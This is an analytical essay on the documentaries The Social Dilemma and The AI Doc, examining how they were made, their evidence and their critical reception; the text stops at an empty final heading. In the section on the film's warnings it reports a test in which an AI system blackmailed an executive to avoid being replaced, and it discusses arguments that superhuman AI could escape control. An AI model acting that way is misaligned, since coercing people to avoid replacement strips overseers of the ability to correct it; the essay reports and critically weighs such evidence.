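While working at Google, Tristan Harris circulated a presentation arguing that the company had a responsibility not to exploit its users' attention. He recalls in *The Social Dilemma* that colleagues were excited by it. "And then… nothing," he says, as quoted in *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma is a hard-hitting eye-opener* (2020), a review in the student newspaper The Mercer Cluster. He left and campaigned for technology that respects people's time. In 2018 he, Aza Raskin and Randy Fernando launched the Center for Humane Technology. Raskin had invented infinite scroll, the feature that loads new posts as long as a user keeps scrolling.

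In the same year the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) began working with Jeff Orlowski, the director of *Chasing Ice*, according to its *Awareness in Action*. Orlowski had studied at Stanford, and many of his friends had gone on to jobs at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In 2017 one of them told him that something was wrong with how the technology was designed, and at first he couldn't make sense of the claim, he said in Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021). The film presents what CHT calls its "core analysis", so CHT was never an outside partner recruited for the release.

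Most of the speakers had built the products they criticise. In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), they introduce themselves by their old jobs. Tim Kendall was Facebook's director of monetisation for five years, Justin Rosenstein co-invented its like button, and Guillaume Chaslot worked at YouTube. People tend to believe someone who testifies against a former employer, and these witnesses knew how the products worked. Understanding how those products affect young teenagers takes a different expertise.

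As Orlowski explained the argument to Mizuho, users pay nothing, so the companies earn their money from advertisers. Advertisers pay more when they can reach exactly the right people, which gives a company a reason to collect as much data as it can and to keep each user looking for as long as possible. Its software builds a model of each user and tests what works. If somebody spends 12 minutes on a site at midday, the software tests what will raise that to 14. Angry posts turn out to spread well, though no engineer wanted that. Each user also sees a different selection, so after ten years neighbours may no longer agree on basic facts.

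Orlowski traces political polarisation, viral misinformation, and rising rates of self-harm and suicide among teenagers to this one business model. His argument is strongest in its first steps. In *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, the Australian media researchers Barnet and Bossio (2020) judged the film's account of how platforms harvest data to target advertisements to be fairly accurate.

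The later steps are causal claims, which need a different kind of evidence. *The dilemma*, a page on the website for *The Social Dilemma*, cites a study of 5,000 people in which heavier social media use was correlated with worse self-reported health and lower life satisfaction. This correlation doesn't establish that social media use was the cause, because unhappy people may spend more time online.

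Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested one step in the film's argument directly. They gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one ranked by software. Orlowski had singled out the move away from chronological feeds as a turning point. He was right about its purpose, since people given the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. But after three months they were no less polarised. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and the users' friends still had the ranked feed, so the result doesn't rule out that ranking contributed to polarisation. It does suggest that the link is weaker or slower than the film implies.

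### Three men in a control room

Orlowski cuts between the interviews and an acted story about a family whose teenage son can't put down his phone. He told Mizuho that test screenings had shown that the material was very dense, and that an audience tires of experts talking without a break. His model was *The Big Short*, a feature film about the 2008 financial crisis in which celebrities interrupt the story to explain financial products. He did the reverse, putting fiction into a documentary to explain software that nobody can see. In *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he and his producer Larissa Rhodes also said they had chosen a family to reach as many kinds of viewer as possible.

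The most disputed scenes show the algorithm as three men, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, who watch the boy from a control room and decide what to send him. "Shall we nudge? Nudge away!" they say. *The Social Dilemma is a half-missed opportunity*, a review from Santa Clara University, finds this portrayal egregious. The film's experts explain that software can do great harm without anyone intending it and makes choices very differently from people, but these scenes show three people scheming. Some viewers may not realise until late in the film that the men represent software.

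This objection is good, and Orlowski's explanation only partly answers it. He needed to show something invisible, and the film correctly teaches viewers that software is constantly testing them. But viewers who picture a schemer will think the remedy is to remove him, even though Orlowski himself argues that the business model would produce the same results under well-meaning managers. *Slaughterbots* avoids some of this confusion because its audience can tell the acted scenes from Russell's own remarks.

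### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook replied to the film in *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), which Bloomberg covered in a report carried by ThePrint (2020) at the beginning of October. The reply makes seven points, on addiction, advertising, algorithms, privacy, polarisation, elections and misinformation. Facebook accused the film of burying the substance in sensationalism. It complained that Orlowski had interviewed nobody who currently worked at the companies and no expert who disagreed with him, and that he had ignored what the companies had done to fix the problems.

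On addiction, Facebook said that it doesn't reward its news feed teams for increasing the time people spend. It cited a 2018 change that favoured posts from friends and family over things like viral videos, which cut use by 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its about 1.4 billion daily users at the time. That is still a real cost for a company that sells advertising, and it is evidence against the idea that Facebook always tries to increase the time people spend. However, in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in which the company's researchers warned that the change had rewarded angry and divisive posts, which is the kind of side effect Orlowski describes.

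On advertising, Facebook denied that users are the product, saying that it doesn't sell their information and that advertisers don't learn who they are. In *Yes, you are the product, and other reasons you shouldn’t believe Facebook*, the journalist Bob Sullivan found this denial so plainly wrong that he had trouble taking the rest of the reply seriously. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because Orlowski's main claim is that the companies sell access to people's attention, which they can do without revealing users' names.

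Facebook's figures make its answer on hate speech look stronger than it is. The company removed over 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and found more than 94% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the posts Facebook removed, so it would be the same if another 22 million had stayed up unnoticed.

It made a stronger case on polarisation, which it pointed out is older than any social network. The experiment with time-ordered feeds later gave that case some support. But the film's website cites an internal Facebook report that attributed 64% of extremist group joins to the company's own algorithms. Both findings could be true, because recommendations may push a small number of people towards extremism while having little effect on the average voter. An experiment that reports averages would easily miss that.

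Facebook also made the fair point that Netflix uses an algorithm to decide who should see *The Social Dilemma*. An algorithm that recommends the film to people likely to watch it will bring in an audience that was already sympathetic.

People with no stake in Facebook also complained about missing voices. A contributor to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, wrote that the programme-makers had apparently preferred "cool tech bros" with unsupported opinions to long-winded professors. Orlowski and Rhodes later said on the CHT podcast that if they made the film again they would add more researchers, activists and people whom social media had harmed. This largely concedes the contributor's point but doesn't address Facebook's, because none of these groups would be included to disagree with the filmmakers.

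### Sixteen things to do

Several reviewers thought the film left people without a next step. The Mercer Cluster's critic noticed that the only practical advice comes over the closing credits, when the speakers describe the rules they follow at home. Barnet and Bossio also found the film better at explaining the problem than at helping people solve it.

Orlowski's company, Exposure Labs, runs a campaign with each of its films. He told Mizuho that it does so because his climate films had mostly drawn people who already understood climate change. For *The Social Dilemma*, his team set out to change how people use technology, how governments regulate it and how companies design it.

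The Social Dilemma's *Take action* page listed sixteen activities in early 2022. The first, under the heading "Fight fire with fire", was to share the film on social media. Visitors could also try a seven-day "reboot" of their habits, download discussion guides, host a screening, or follow a bill in Congress to ban surveillance advertising, which uses data about people to target them. The page had classroom materials for teachers and a ready-made agreement about phones for families. Visitors could also join a boycott of Facebook advertising or get a discount on a ten-week certificate in digital wellness.

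Some of the campaign's sixteen actions take almost no effort and others take a good deal, but very few put pressure on anyone in particular. The page offered a way to "track" the bill, which Congress did not pass. Completing the reboot may well help a person sleep better, but it doesn't change the advertising model that Orlowski blames for everything else. The campaign offered a wide range of actions because a film for every family attracts people who want different things. The Geneva campaigners could ask for a single treaty because they knew exactly who was in the city that week.

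The list also included an invitation to join Harris, Raskin and Fernando at the Center for Humane Technology, under the heading "Grow the humane tech movement".

### Where the 100 million came from

The best audience figure for *The Social Dilemma* comes from Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2020), a report to shareholders filed with the US financial regulator. It says that 38 million member households chose to watch the film in its first 28 days. At that time Netflix counted a household once it had played a title for two minutes, so nearly one in five of its roughly 195 million paying members had at least started the film. It was the second most watched documentary feature in Netflix's history, behind *American Murder*, a crime film projected to reach 52 million households.

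The film's website then reported the 38 million households as 38 million viewers. By November 2021, CHT gave the audience as more than 100 million people in 190 countries and 30 languages. A later CHT page gives the total as "100+ million viewers" "as of 2025", although CHT had published the same figure four years earlier. In a 2026 podcast interview, Harris put the audience at 150 million, according to *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?* on the entertainment site Netflix Junkie.

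CHT doesn't explain where the 100 million figure comes from, and it isn't in Netflix's filing. The figure isn't absurd, since two to three viewers in each of the 38 million households would make about 100 million, and more people will have seen the film since. But this assumes that every household that played two minutes watched as a group and stayed to the end. Netflix was available in roughly 190 countries, so that number describes where people could have seen the film. A cautious description is that tens of millions of households began watching it within a month, which is enormous for a documentary, and that the number of people who finished it is unknown.

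### What the film can take credit for

*The Social Dilemma* reached politicians. Orlowski was delighted when Senator Lindsey Graham asked the heads of Facebook and Twitter at a hearing whether they had seen it. CHT claims a much larger effect, saying the film helped create the conditions for the lawsuit that 42 state attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023 over features they said were addictive and harmful to children. CHT also says the attorneys general themselves cited the film as a catalyst.

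CHT's page has no quotation or document to support this. Parts of the page also look unfinished. Its list of groups inspired by the film ends in "TK", an editor's mark for text still to come. The timing suggests another cause that was at least as important. Haugen's leak in the autumn of 2021 included Facebook's own research on Instagram and teenagers, and a group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram within weeks. Lawyers can use a company's internal research in court in a way that they can't use a documentary. The film may have contributed by making officials and parents readier to believe what Haugen showed them, but that is very hard to measure.

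There is little research on ordinary viewers. Researchers in Indonesia interviewed seven students from one secondary school about how they understood the message of *The Social Dilemma*, selecting them by how addicted they were to social media. Such interviews can show how teenagers interpret a scene, but not whether the film changed what anyone believed or did. The film had a much larger audience than *The Age of Stupid*, but there seems to be no study of it as careful as Howell's surveys of that film. Exposure Labs assessed its own campaigns and employed someone to oversee that work, according to the Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *The Social Dilemma* (2021), but this was not an independent assessment.

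The clearest beneficiary was CHT, a three-year-old non-profit that gained an audience of its own. According to The Social Dilemma's *Impact Highlights* (2021), the campaign's report on its first months, the film helped CHT reach new audiences and "unlock new funding". CHT's podcast rose to first place among technology podcasts on Apple and had 4.6 million downloads. CHT held 16 online events with more than 4,000 attendees in total, or about one for every 9,500 of the film's 38 million households. These figures also come from people with an interest in the film's success, but downloads and attendance are easier to count than changes in opinion.

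In the same report CHT's chief operating officer, Rebecca Lendl, wrote of "the existential threat posed by persuasive technology". Polarisation and teenage depression, however serious, are societal rather than existential risks, but CHT was using the language of existential risk about social media two years before it took up AI in 2023. By then it had a podcast, a mailing list, former insiders used to speaking on camera, and a film that officials remembered.

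## How The AI Doc was made and what it tells its audience

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people inside AI companies began calling Tristan Harris and his colleagues. They wanted help to raise awareness and "wake up the institutions", he told Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates. On another podcast, Talk Easy, he compared the calls to hearing from Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb. Harris doesn't name the callers in either account, so the story depends on his word.

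On 9 March 2023, Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called *The AI Dilemma*. They argued that humanity's first contact with AI had been social media, through software that chooses what people see, and that it had gone badly. They described chatbots and image generators as the second contact and said companies were again racing to release them. The talk's most quoted claim was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because we can't control AI. It came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, but fewer than 200 people answered that question, which also covered permanent loss of human power. A safer but still alarming version is that half of a small group of volunteers put existential risk from AI at 10% or more.

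Harris and Raskin already knew the team behind the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, directors Daniel Kwan and Daniel Scheinert and producer Jonathan Wang. In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Wang says he listened to hundreds of hours of Harris and Raskin's podcast during the pandemic and got in touch. The five met in San Francisco during the film's original run. Harris remembers the meeting as coming after the March 2023 Oscars, where the film won seven awards, and several months before ChatGPT. That can't be right, because ChatGPT came out before the Oscars. Kwan's account fits the dates better. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, he says "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" approached him and Wang about AI in the week after the ceremony.

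*Navalny*, a film about the Russian opposition leader, won the Oscar for best documentary on the same night. Kwan and Wang had met its makers during the awards season, and they asked its director, Daniel Roher, to make a film about AI. He refused with an expletive. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that the producers told him the film was very important and he had to do it. Roher then brought in Charlie Tyrell, who makes short documentaries with stop-motion animation.

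Kwan and Wang had hoped to finish in nine months, but the film took almost three years to reach audiences. Focus Features, a distributor owned by Universal Pictures, bought the worldwide rights in October 2024. *The AI Doc* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026, in the theatre where *The Social Dilemma* had opened six years earlier.

Harris and Raskin therefore helped to start the film and then appeared in it as experts. Harris has no financial stake in its success, according to WTOP, but he does have a cause to promote. Roher gives a more personal reason for the film in a clip that Shapira played, where he tells an interviewee that he started making it because his wife was six months pregnant. But he told TheWrap, an entertainment news site, that he had impulsively suggested building the film around the baby on a Zoom call. His worry about his child may be sincere, but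 the project didn't begin with it.

### Eighty emails and six replies

Three weeks after the Oscars, the producer Ted Tremper, who had worked on the satirical news programme *The Daily Show*, emailed more than 80 leading figures in AI. Six replied, and he gained their trust through off-the-record conversations. They eventually helped him reach the heads of the AI companies. The team also tried to make contact through relatives and office staff. Roher described asking who knew a chief executive's chief of staff, or the babysitter of someone's child.

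Silverstein says the team interviewed more than 40 people on camera, after preliminary interviews with about 140. Tremper says he did more than a hundred background interviews himself and found confidential sources, current or former employees, at every major AI company. The transcripts run to about 3,300 pages. The film lasts 104 minutes, so even without any animation or family footage, 40 speakers would have had about two and a half minutes each. At times, 12 directors, producers and editors were working on it at once.

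Recruiting people through the contacts of earlier contacts is a sensible way for a journalist to get past a press office, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. The number of interviewees on each side depends on whom Tremper could reach and whom the producers wanted, so viewers can't infer from it how many experts hold each view.

Tremper reached the chief executives of three of the five companies the film treats as leaders of the race: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Accounts of the other two differ. Silverstein, writing for the Sundance Institute, says that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both declined. According to Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026), Musk agreed to take part but never showed up, and Zuckerberg never returned the call.

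### What is AI?

Roher begins by asking his guests what AI is, and they struggle to answer. The scene gets a laugh and reassures viewers that they needn't be embarrassed by their ignorance. Roher calls himself a proxy for everyone, "a pea-brain regular person" trying to understand what is going on. Tremper says that the film assumes no knowledge, citing his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop but could explain the technology after watching the film.

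An expert who uses jargon has to stop and explain it to Roher. Lowell Meyer, one of the cinematographers, kept a third, handheld camera ready for Roher's reactions. In Film Obsessive's *DP Lowell A. Meyer on The AI Doc*, he recalls turning it towards Roher just in time to film him saying "That sounds bad" at the end of someone's long explanation of AI risk.

The film introduces the technology through researchers including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. They explain that modern AI systems learn from more text than a person could read in several lifetimes. Programmers don't write the rules these systems follow, so even their makers can't fully explain why they produce a particular answer, as TechRepublic reports in *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future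 of Humanity* (2026). Few of the industry's critics or defenders who appear later in the film would object to this explanation.

Tyrell and a team in Canada supplied the pictures. AI appears as hundreds of wooden cubes that rearrange themselves into other objects in stop-motion, according to SLUG Magazine's *My Worries Remain After Watching The AI Doc* (2026), and the title cards come from Roher's painted sketchbooks. Kwan wanted the film to feel handmade because he thought technology documentaries all looked alike. The cubes are also much harder to mistake for a villain than the three scheming men who represented software in *The Social Dilemma*, a choice its reviewers criticized. But the cubes can only illustrate an explanation, and finding them charming gives viewers no more reason to believe it.

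### The warnings

The first group of speakers expects things to go very badly. Besides Harris and Raskin, it includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could outperform people at most mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, thinks AGI might become superhuman this decade. When Roher asks Yudkowsky about the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects him and says he expects a quick extermination.

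The central argument is that people will not be able to control a system much cleverer than they are. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research collective EleutherAI, illustrates this with ants. People don't hate ants, he says, but if they want to build a highway where an anthill stands, it "sucks for the ant".

Leahy's analogy is a reply to the common objection that a machine would have to hate people to kill them. Indifference would be enough if the machine were powerful and people were in its way. But the analogy depends on the two claims that sceptics dispute most, that such a machine is coming and that its makers will fail to give it any concern for human life. Unlike the ants in the analogy, people would design the thing that might threaten them.

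The film also includes some experimental evidence. Silverstein summarises the example as an AI system blackmailing an executive to avoid being replaced. This happened in a fictional scenario that researchers had devised to test the system. An experiment of this kind can show that a system is capable of certain behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use or whether it would lead to anything like extinction.

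When Roher asks whether this is a terrible time to have a child, Harris answers that he knows people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Reviewers remembered this remark best, and the audience at Sundance reacted to it audibly.

The sentence works because it applies a forecast about humanity to a particular child. It also implies a date, about 2039 for a baby born in 2025, since American children start high school at about 14. "Don't expect" suggests that these people think survival is less likely than not, a much stronger claim than the 10% in *The AI Dilemma*.

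The remark is weak evidence because Harris is reporting what unnamed people believe, without their reasons. People who choose to work on AI risk are usually more worried about it than other researchers, so the experts are self-selected too. The remark could be true even if nearly everyone else in the field expects those children to graduate. Harris's own position is less specific. He told Shapira that he put the chance of a bad future at more than 50% if society doesn't change course, and a bad future could include outcomes well short of extinction.

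### The question about children

In the film's account, Roher goes home after these interviews and tells his pregnant wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, everything he has heard. She tells him to go and find some hope. The pregnancy is the film's reason for moving from one set of experts to the next, and the source of the question Roher asks all of them.

Kwan said the team needed a single story because AI could affect almost any part of life and had no one obvious worst case to show. *The Day After* could show what a nuclear attack would look like, and everyone could agree that they didn't want it. Both directors were expecting their first children, who were born a week apart, and the producers saw a parallel with humanity bringing something new and unpredictable into the world. Tyrell calls the family scenes "lily pads", places for the audience to rest between difficult ideas.

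Asking about children is a clever way to interview people who are used to speaking in abstractions. A researcher can calmly discuss a 10% risk of extinction, but it is harder to tell an expectant father to his face whether he has made a mistake. The answers are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, though. Someone who sees a one in five chance of extinction within 15 years might still decide to have a child, as plenty of people who feared nuclear war did in the 1950s. People who say yes to having children may think the risk is low, or only that life is worth having anyway.

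TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) instead criticizes the device for making a problem that faces everybody seem to be about Roher's peace of mind.

### The optimists

The second group immediately answers yes to Roher's question. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology, says that children born today are entering "a period of glorious transformation". Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, also speak about what AI could do for medicine, the climate and resource management. Other promises include a private tutor for every child and full control of the planet's climate. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, is also interviewed.

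Their most serious argument is that if AI will find treatments for diseases that kill millions of people a year, then each year of delay will let people die who could have been saved. This is sound if going faster would bring the treatments sooner and they would reach the people who need them. It also depends on going faster not greatly increasing the risk of a disaster that would kill more people than the treatments save, which the first group disputes.

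These hopes have some support from real breakthroughs in medical research, which *THE AI DOC* (DiCristino, 2026) mentions among the things that cheer Roher up. The larger promises, like the warnings, are forecasts, and several of the forecasters have a financial stake in the outcome. Amodei's company sells AI, and Reid Hoffman, another guest, has invested heavily in the technology.

Reviewers call the two camps "doomers", who expect AI to bring catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want companies to build it faster. Both names are informal and often hostile. They fit Yudkowsky and Verdon well enough, but they fit Daniela Amodei much less well, because she co-founded a company that builds powerful AI and says it worries about the dangers.

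After presenting the optimists, the film links AI's promises to its threats. As Reality TV World summarises it, an AI system that could help cure cancer could also help somebody make a biological weapon. Harris adds on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that the two sides are unequal, because cancer drugs don't prevent a biological attack, while an attack could destroy the society that would have used the drugs. This is a good reason not to simply subtract harms from benefits, but it is less convincing as a general rule because some benefits do protect against some harms. Faster vaccine design, for example, would help in a pandemic whether or not someone had started it deliberately.

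### The critics of present harms

A third group thinks both camps are focusing on the wrong things. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, and Emily Bender, a computational linguist, talk about what the industry is already doing. Data centres use vast amounts of electricity and water, some of them in parts of the United States that suffer from drought. Bender argues that the usual way of talking about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting". The interviewees also include Timnit Gebru, who worked with Joy Buolamwini on the face-recognition study behind *Coded Bias*, and Deborah Raji, who worked on a follow-up.

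The film also covers teenage suicides after conversations with ChatGPT, sexual deepfakes and apps that "undress" people in photographs. These are societal risks in the strict sense, and some have identifiable victims. A reporter can check a water bill or a court filing, but not Leahy's highway or Diamandis's transformation. The events happened, though people can still dispute their causes, especially in the suicides.

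Critics of AI's present harms have the least clearly defined place in the film, although their evidence is the easiest to check. Tremper describes the film as moving from the warnings to the optimists to the chief executives, and he mentions no separate part for present harms. Screen Anarchy says the film "speedruns" through the environmental and economic harms. The child question may be part of the reason. It is about the future, so it suits people who make predictions, and Bender objects that predictions distract from the people AI is harming today.

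### The chief executives

Roher still has no answer, so he decides to ask the people building the technology. By now he has heard that five companies are competing for an enormous prize and may put speed ahead of safety. The film's shorthand for the choice is "lock it up" or "let it rip", according to Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc*.

Altman says, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." He adds that today's children will never be smarter than AI, and that this unsettles him a little. When Roher asks him to promise that everything will be all right, Altman replies, "That is impossible," and talks about his company's safety testing. Dario Amodei says that "this train isn't going to stop".

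In these interviews, the heads of the AI companies say openly that their products could cause a catastrophe. Tremper finds this unlike anything from the makers of asbestos or leaded petrol, who hid the dangers of theirs. People usually give extra weight to an admission that seems to damage the person making it. It's less clear that this one does, because some of Tremper's interviewees told him that talk of enormous power, including enormous danger, is hype that raises share prices and attracts capital. The admission might be both sincere and good for business, and viewers can't tell from an interview how much each motive matters.

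Zuckerberg's refusal to take part also left the film without a chief executive who was likely to tell Roher that fears of an AI catastrophe are mistaken. Zuckerberg had called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017, and he did not sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it.

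Roher also had little time to press his guests. Meyer says that some of them, including Altman and Sutskever, were available for only about an hour. The crew couldn't go back to Altman, but they could film Roher afterwards, in his office or at a camera rental shop, asking a follow-up question or reacting. Documentary makers often do this, and Meyer is open about it. But he doesn't say which shots in the finished film were made this way, so viewers can't always assume that an interviewee heard the question Roher asks on screen.

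The film attributes the AI race to incentives. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and each fears losing to the other most. Racing is then the safer choice whatever the rival does, so both race, even if both would prefer that neither did. In October 2026 Harris told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that this changes once the fear of everybody losing outweighs the fear of losing to a competitor. But fear alone might not be enough, because a company that expects its rival to continue regardless has little reason to stop unless its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. Each company needs some assurance that the other will slow down too, and companies can't easily give each other that without governments or inspectors.

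### The closing appeal

The film proposes international coordination, modeled on the nuclear agreements of the last century. It also calls for more openness from companies, legal liability for harm, and regulation that can change with the technology. It uses a montage of babies to remind viewers that people have survived earlier upheavals. Reviews on Reels' *The AI Doc* (2026) sums up the message as holding those at the top to account, and calls it blunt and generic but perhaps the most practical thing the film could honestly say.

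DiCristino found the ending, with its advice to write to one's congressperson, unearned. Seconds before the appeal, Lindy makes a remark that anticipates how naive it will sound, and DiCristino was annoyed that the directors noticed the problem and went ahead anyway.

Kwan says that this last part lists several ways to engage with the issue in everyday life, because AI will reach people through different jobs and worries. Wang, for example, came to the issue through concern for the environment. Raskin advises people who feel powerless to ask what all teachers or lawyers could do together, rather than what one could do alone. That is sensible, but it leaves the organising, which is the hardest part, to the viewer. *The AI Doc* asks for a general change of direction, whereas *Slaughterbots* asked for a treaty on one kind of weapon. A legislator could respond to many letters asking for a general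 change with only a speech. The film sends viewers who want something more specific to its website.

Wang compares the film to a first date that the makers hope will lead to a second and a third. By that standard, the ending succeeds if viewers stay interested.

### Apocaloptimism

Roher says that he is not an optimist and doesn't believe that the apocalypse is coming, and that AI is "both at the same time". Humanity can't both go extinct and enjoy a golden age, so he seems to mean that either future is still possible and that people can influence which one they get. He describes a narrow path between the two, which people can follow if they are careful.

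The word "apocaloptimist" describes an attitude to uncertainty, so somebody who thinks the risk of disaster is 2% could adopt it as easily as somebody who thinks it is 60%. It therefore suits a broad movement but is a poor guide to policy, since those two people would probably accept very different sacrifices to reduce the risk.

The producers wanted the film to follow their own experience of learning about AI. Wang says they first discovered that it is bad, then that it is good, then that it is both, and finally asked what follows. He thinks the most damaging belief is that nothing can be done, which he calls a lie people are told about the technology. So the film has to frighten viewers enough to make them care, then persuade them that the outcome isn't settled. Frightening them without persuading them risks despondency, which Raskin suggests is sometimes "agency with nowhere to go".

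Howell's study of *The Age of Stupid* gives this idea some support, since viewers accepted the film's terrifying forecast but soon lost their new motivation to act. The study doesn't show that a hopeful ending would have kept them motivated. Some viewers of *The AI Doc* also missed its hopeful message. One journalist kept telling Kwan and Wang "It's over, man", and DiCristino left convinced that nobody can do anything about AI.

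In October 2026, after AI systems had carried out several hacks, Roher told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life.

### Why the opposed camps speak at length

At the end of each interview, Tremper asked how the team could ruin a documentary about AI. Some people told him not to make a killer-robot film that covered only the dangers. Others warned him not to take the industry's claims seriously, which they considered all hype. He used the answers to learn what each camp would find unfair, and he asked his guests to convince him of their views so that he could present them properly.

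Wang feared that any group the film left out would try to discredit it. Kwan was more worried about political polarization in America. He argues that when an issue splits the public into two hostile halves, only what people with money and power want gets done. AI is one of the few subjects on which many people on both the left and the right want action, and he didn't want the film to divide them. He hoped that including everyone from the critics to the chief executives would show where they already agreed.

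The time it took to make the film also shaped its content. Diane Becker, another producer, said the film was out of date from the minute they started making it, and Harris warned on camera that any example in it would look "absolutely clumsy" by the time it was released. The team therefore concentrated on what would still be true in several years, such as how the technology works and what drives companies to hurry. This was a reasonable response to a fast-moving subject, and it helps explain why the film offers so much testimony and analogy and relatively few test results that a viewer could look up.

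Raskin says the film has a point of view but doesn't hit people over the head with it. Kwan hopes viewers will leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". Verdon and other accelerationists would reject that. The optimists get plenty of time to describe the benefits of AI, but the film treats those benefits as a reason to steer AI development, while some of the optimists had offered them as a reason to speed it up. The makers can honestly reach a conclusion that some interviewees don't share, but they can't also claim, as they sometimes come close to doing, that it is just the common ground among all the camps.

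### What the makers hope a film can do

Harris and Raskin have wanted "a Day After for AI" since they gave *The AI Dilemma*. As they tell it on the Center for Humane Technology podcast, President Reagan saw *The Day After* and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He came to see nuclear war as something everyone would lose, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to cut nuclear arsenals. Harris admits that the film didn't solve the problem by itself but says it "crystallized a mass movement" against nuclear weapons.

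The movement against nuclear weapons predated the film. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, well over a year before the broadcast, and Crossen and colleagues didn't find the large change in public attitudes that many people had expected. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, is also a more obvious cause of the treaty than a television drama. Reagan's diary is the best evidence that the film had an effect, but the effect was on one extremely powerful viewer, which supports private screenings for officials more than a wide release.

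Harris nevertheless wants the widest possible audience, partly because he wants the risks of AI to become common knowledge. This requires more than each person knowing about them. Each must also know that the others know, and that the others know he does. Someone may be privately worried about AI but say nothing because the family only ever talks about how useful it is. If the whole family is worried but none of them knows that the others are, nobody suggests doing anything. Watching a film together could get them talking about it.

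The makers' best argument for seeing *The AI Doc* in a cinema is that people watch it together and can hear strangers gasp. Kwan says that test audiences were glad of the company and that people start talking to each other as soon as the credits roll. The film's makers have an interest in noticing such conversations, and a conversation between strangers is far from an organised movement. Still, his account fits what happened with *Gasland*, whose local screenings brought worried neighbours together.

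Harris's other model is *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which Al Gore argued for a single conclusion and gave his opponents no time to reply. Roher, by contrast, gives his opponents a large share of the film. Harris has the earlier film's influence in mind, and his hopes for this one depend on people being alarmed once they understand AI. He says in the Associated Press story carried by WTOP that if 99% of people understood the basics of what is happening, they would say "That doesn't sound good". But several of Roher's guests understand the basics as well as anyone and are enthusiastic about what is happening.

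## The dispute over the film's accuracy and balance

Most reviewers of *The AI Doc* admired Roher's access to the leaders of the AI industry, but many thought he wasted it. Critics made three main objections: he questioned the chief executives too gently, he gave forecasts of extinction more authority than the evidence supports, and he let speculative dangers crowd out harms that AI is already causing. Some people who fear extinction complained instead that the film leaves out important parts of their case.

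### Gentle questions

*The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, a review in The Verge (Pulliam-Moore, 2026), calls Roher's questions to the executives "softball". By the time the film opened, Altman was facing criticism over a deal to supply models to the US Department of Defense, and Dario Amodei had spent weeks fighting the department over access to Anthropic's models. Roher couldn't have predicted either dispute, but military use of AI was already an issue while he was making the film, since OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on it in January 2024.

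Screen Daily calls the film "toothless" and contrasts it with *Navalny*, in which Roher occasionally asked tough questions of a man he plainly admired. He seems to have had tough questions for Altman too. *'The AI Doc' Directors Call the AI Economy a Ponzi Scheme* (IBTimes Singapore, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair that everything Altman says and does is "calculated", and that a "Ponzi scheme" is propping up the AI economy. The Ponzi remark doesn't appear in the film. Roher may have formed these opinions only after the interviews, but he could still have included them in his narration.

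In *Movie Review*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends Roher's gentle interviewing. He points out that Roher lacks the technical knowledge for a hard-hitting interview, and thinks he was better off keeping his guests talking earnestly. A hostile interviewer might have got only prepared answers, and would probably not have heard Altman admit that he can't promise a good outcome.

That is a good defence of Roher's tone, but it doesn't excuse him from checking what people told him. Altman said that OpenAI could make AI safe partly by using its lead over its rivals. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI led Anthropic even then. A line of narration could have raised the doubt without confrontation, and the crew was already filming Roher's reactions and follow-up questions after his guests had left.

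Emily Bender agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to help his audience make sense of the public argument. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) accuse Roher of doing no fact-checking. One speaker claims, unchallenged, that AI can generate images "from scratch", though image generators depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. They also noticed that many clips in the third group of interviews feature people already seen in the first two. The editing therefore partly created the story of a father who learns as he hears from one camp and then the next.

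### How much authority the forecasts deserve

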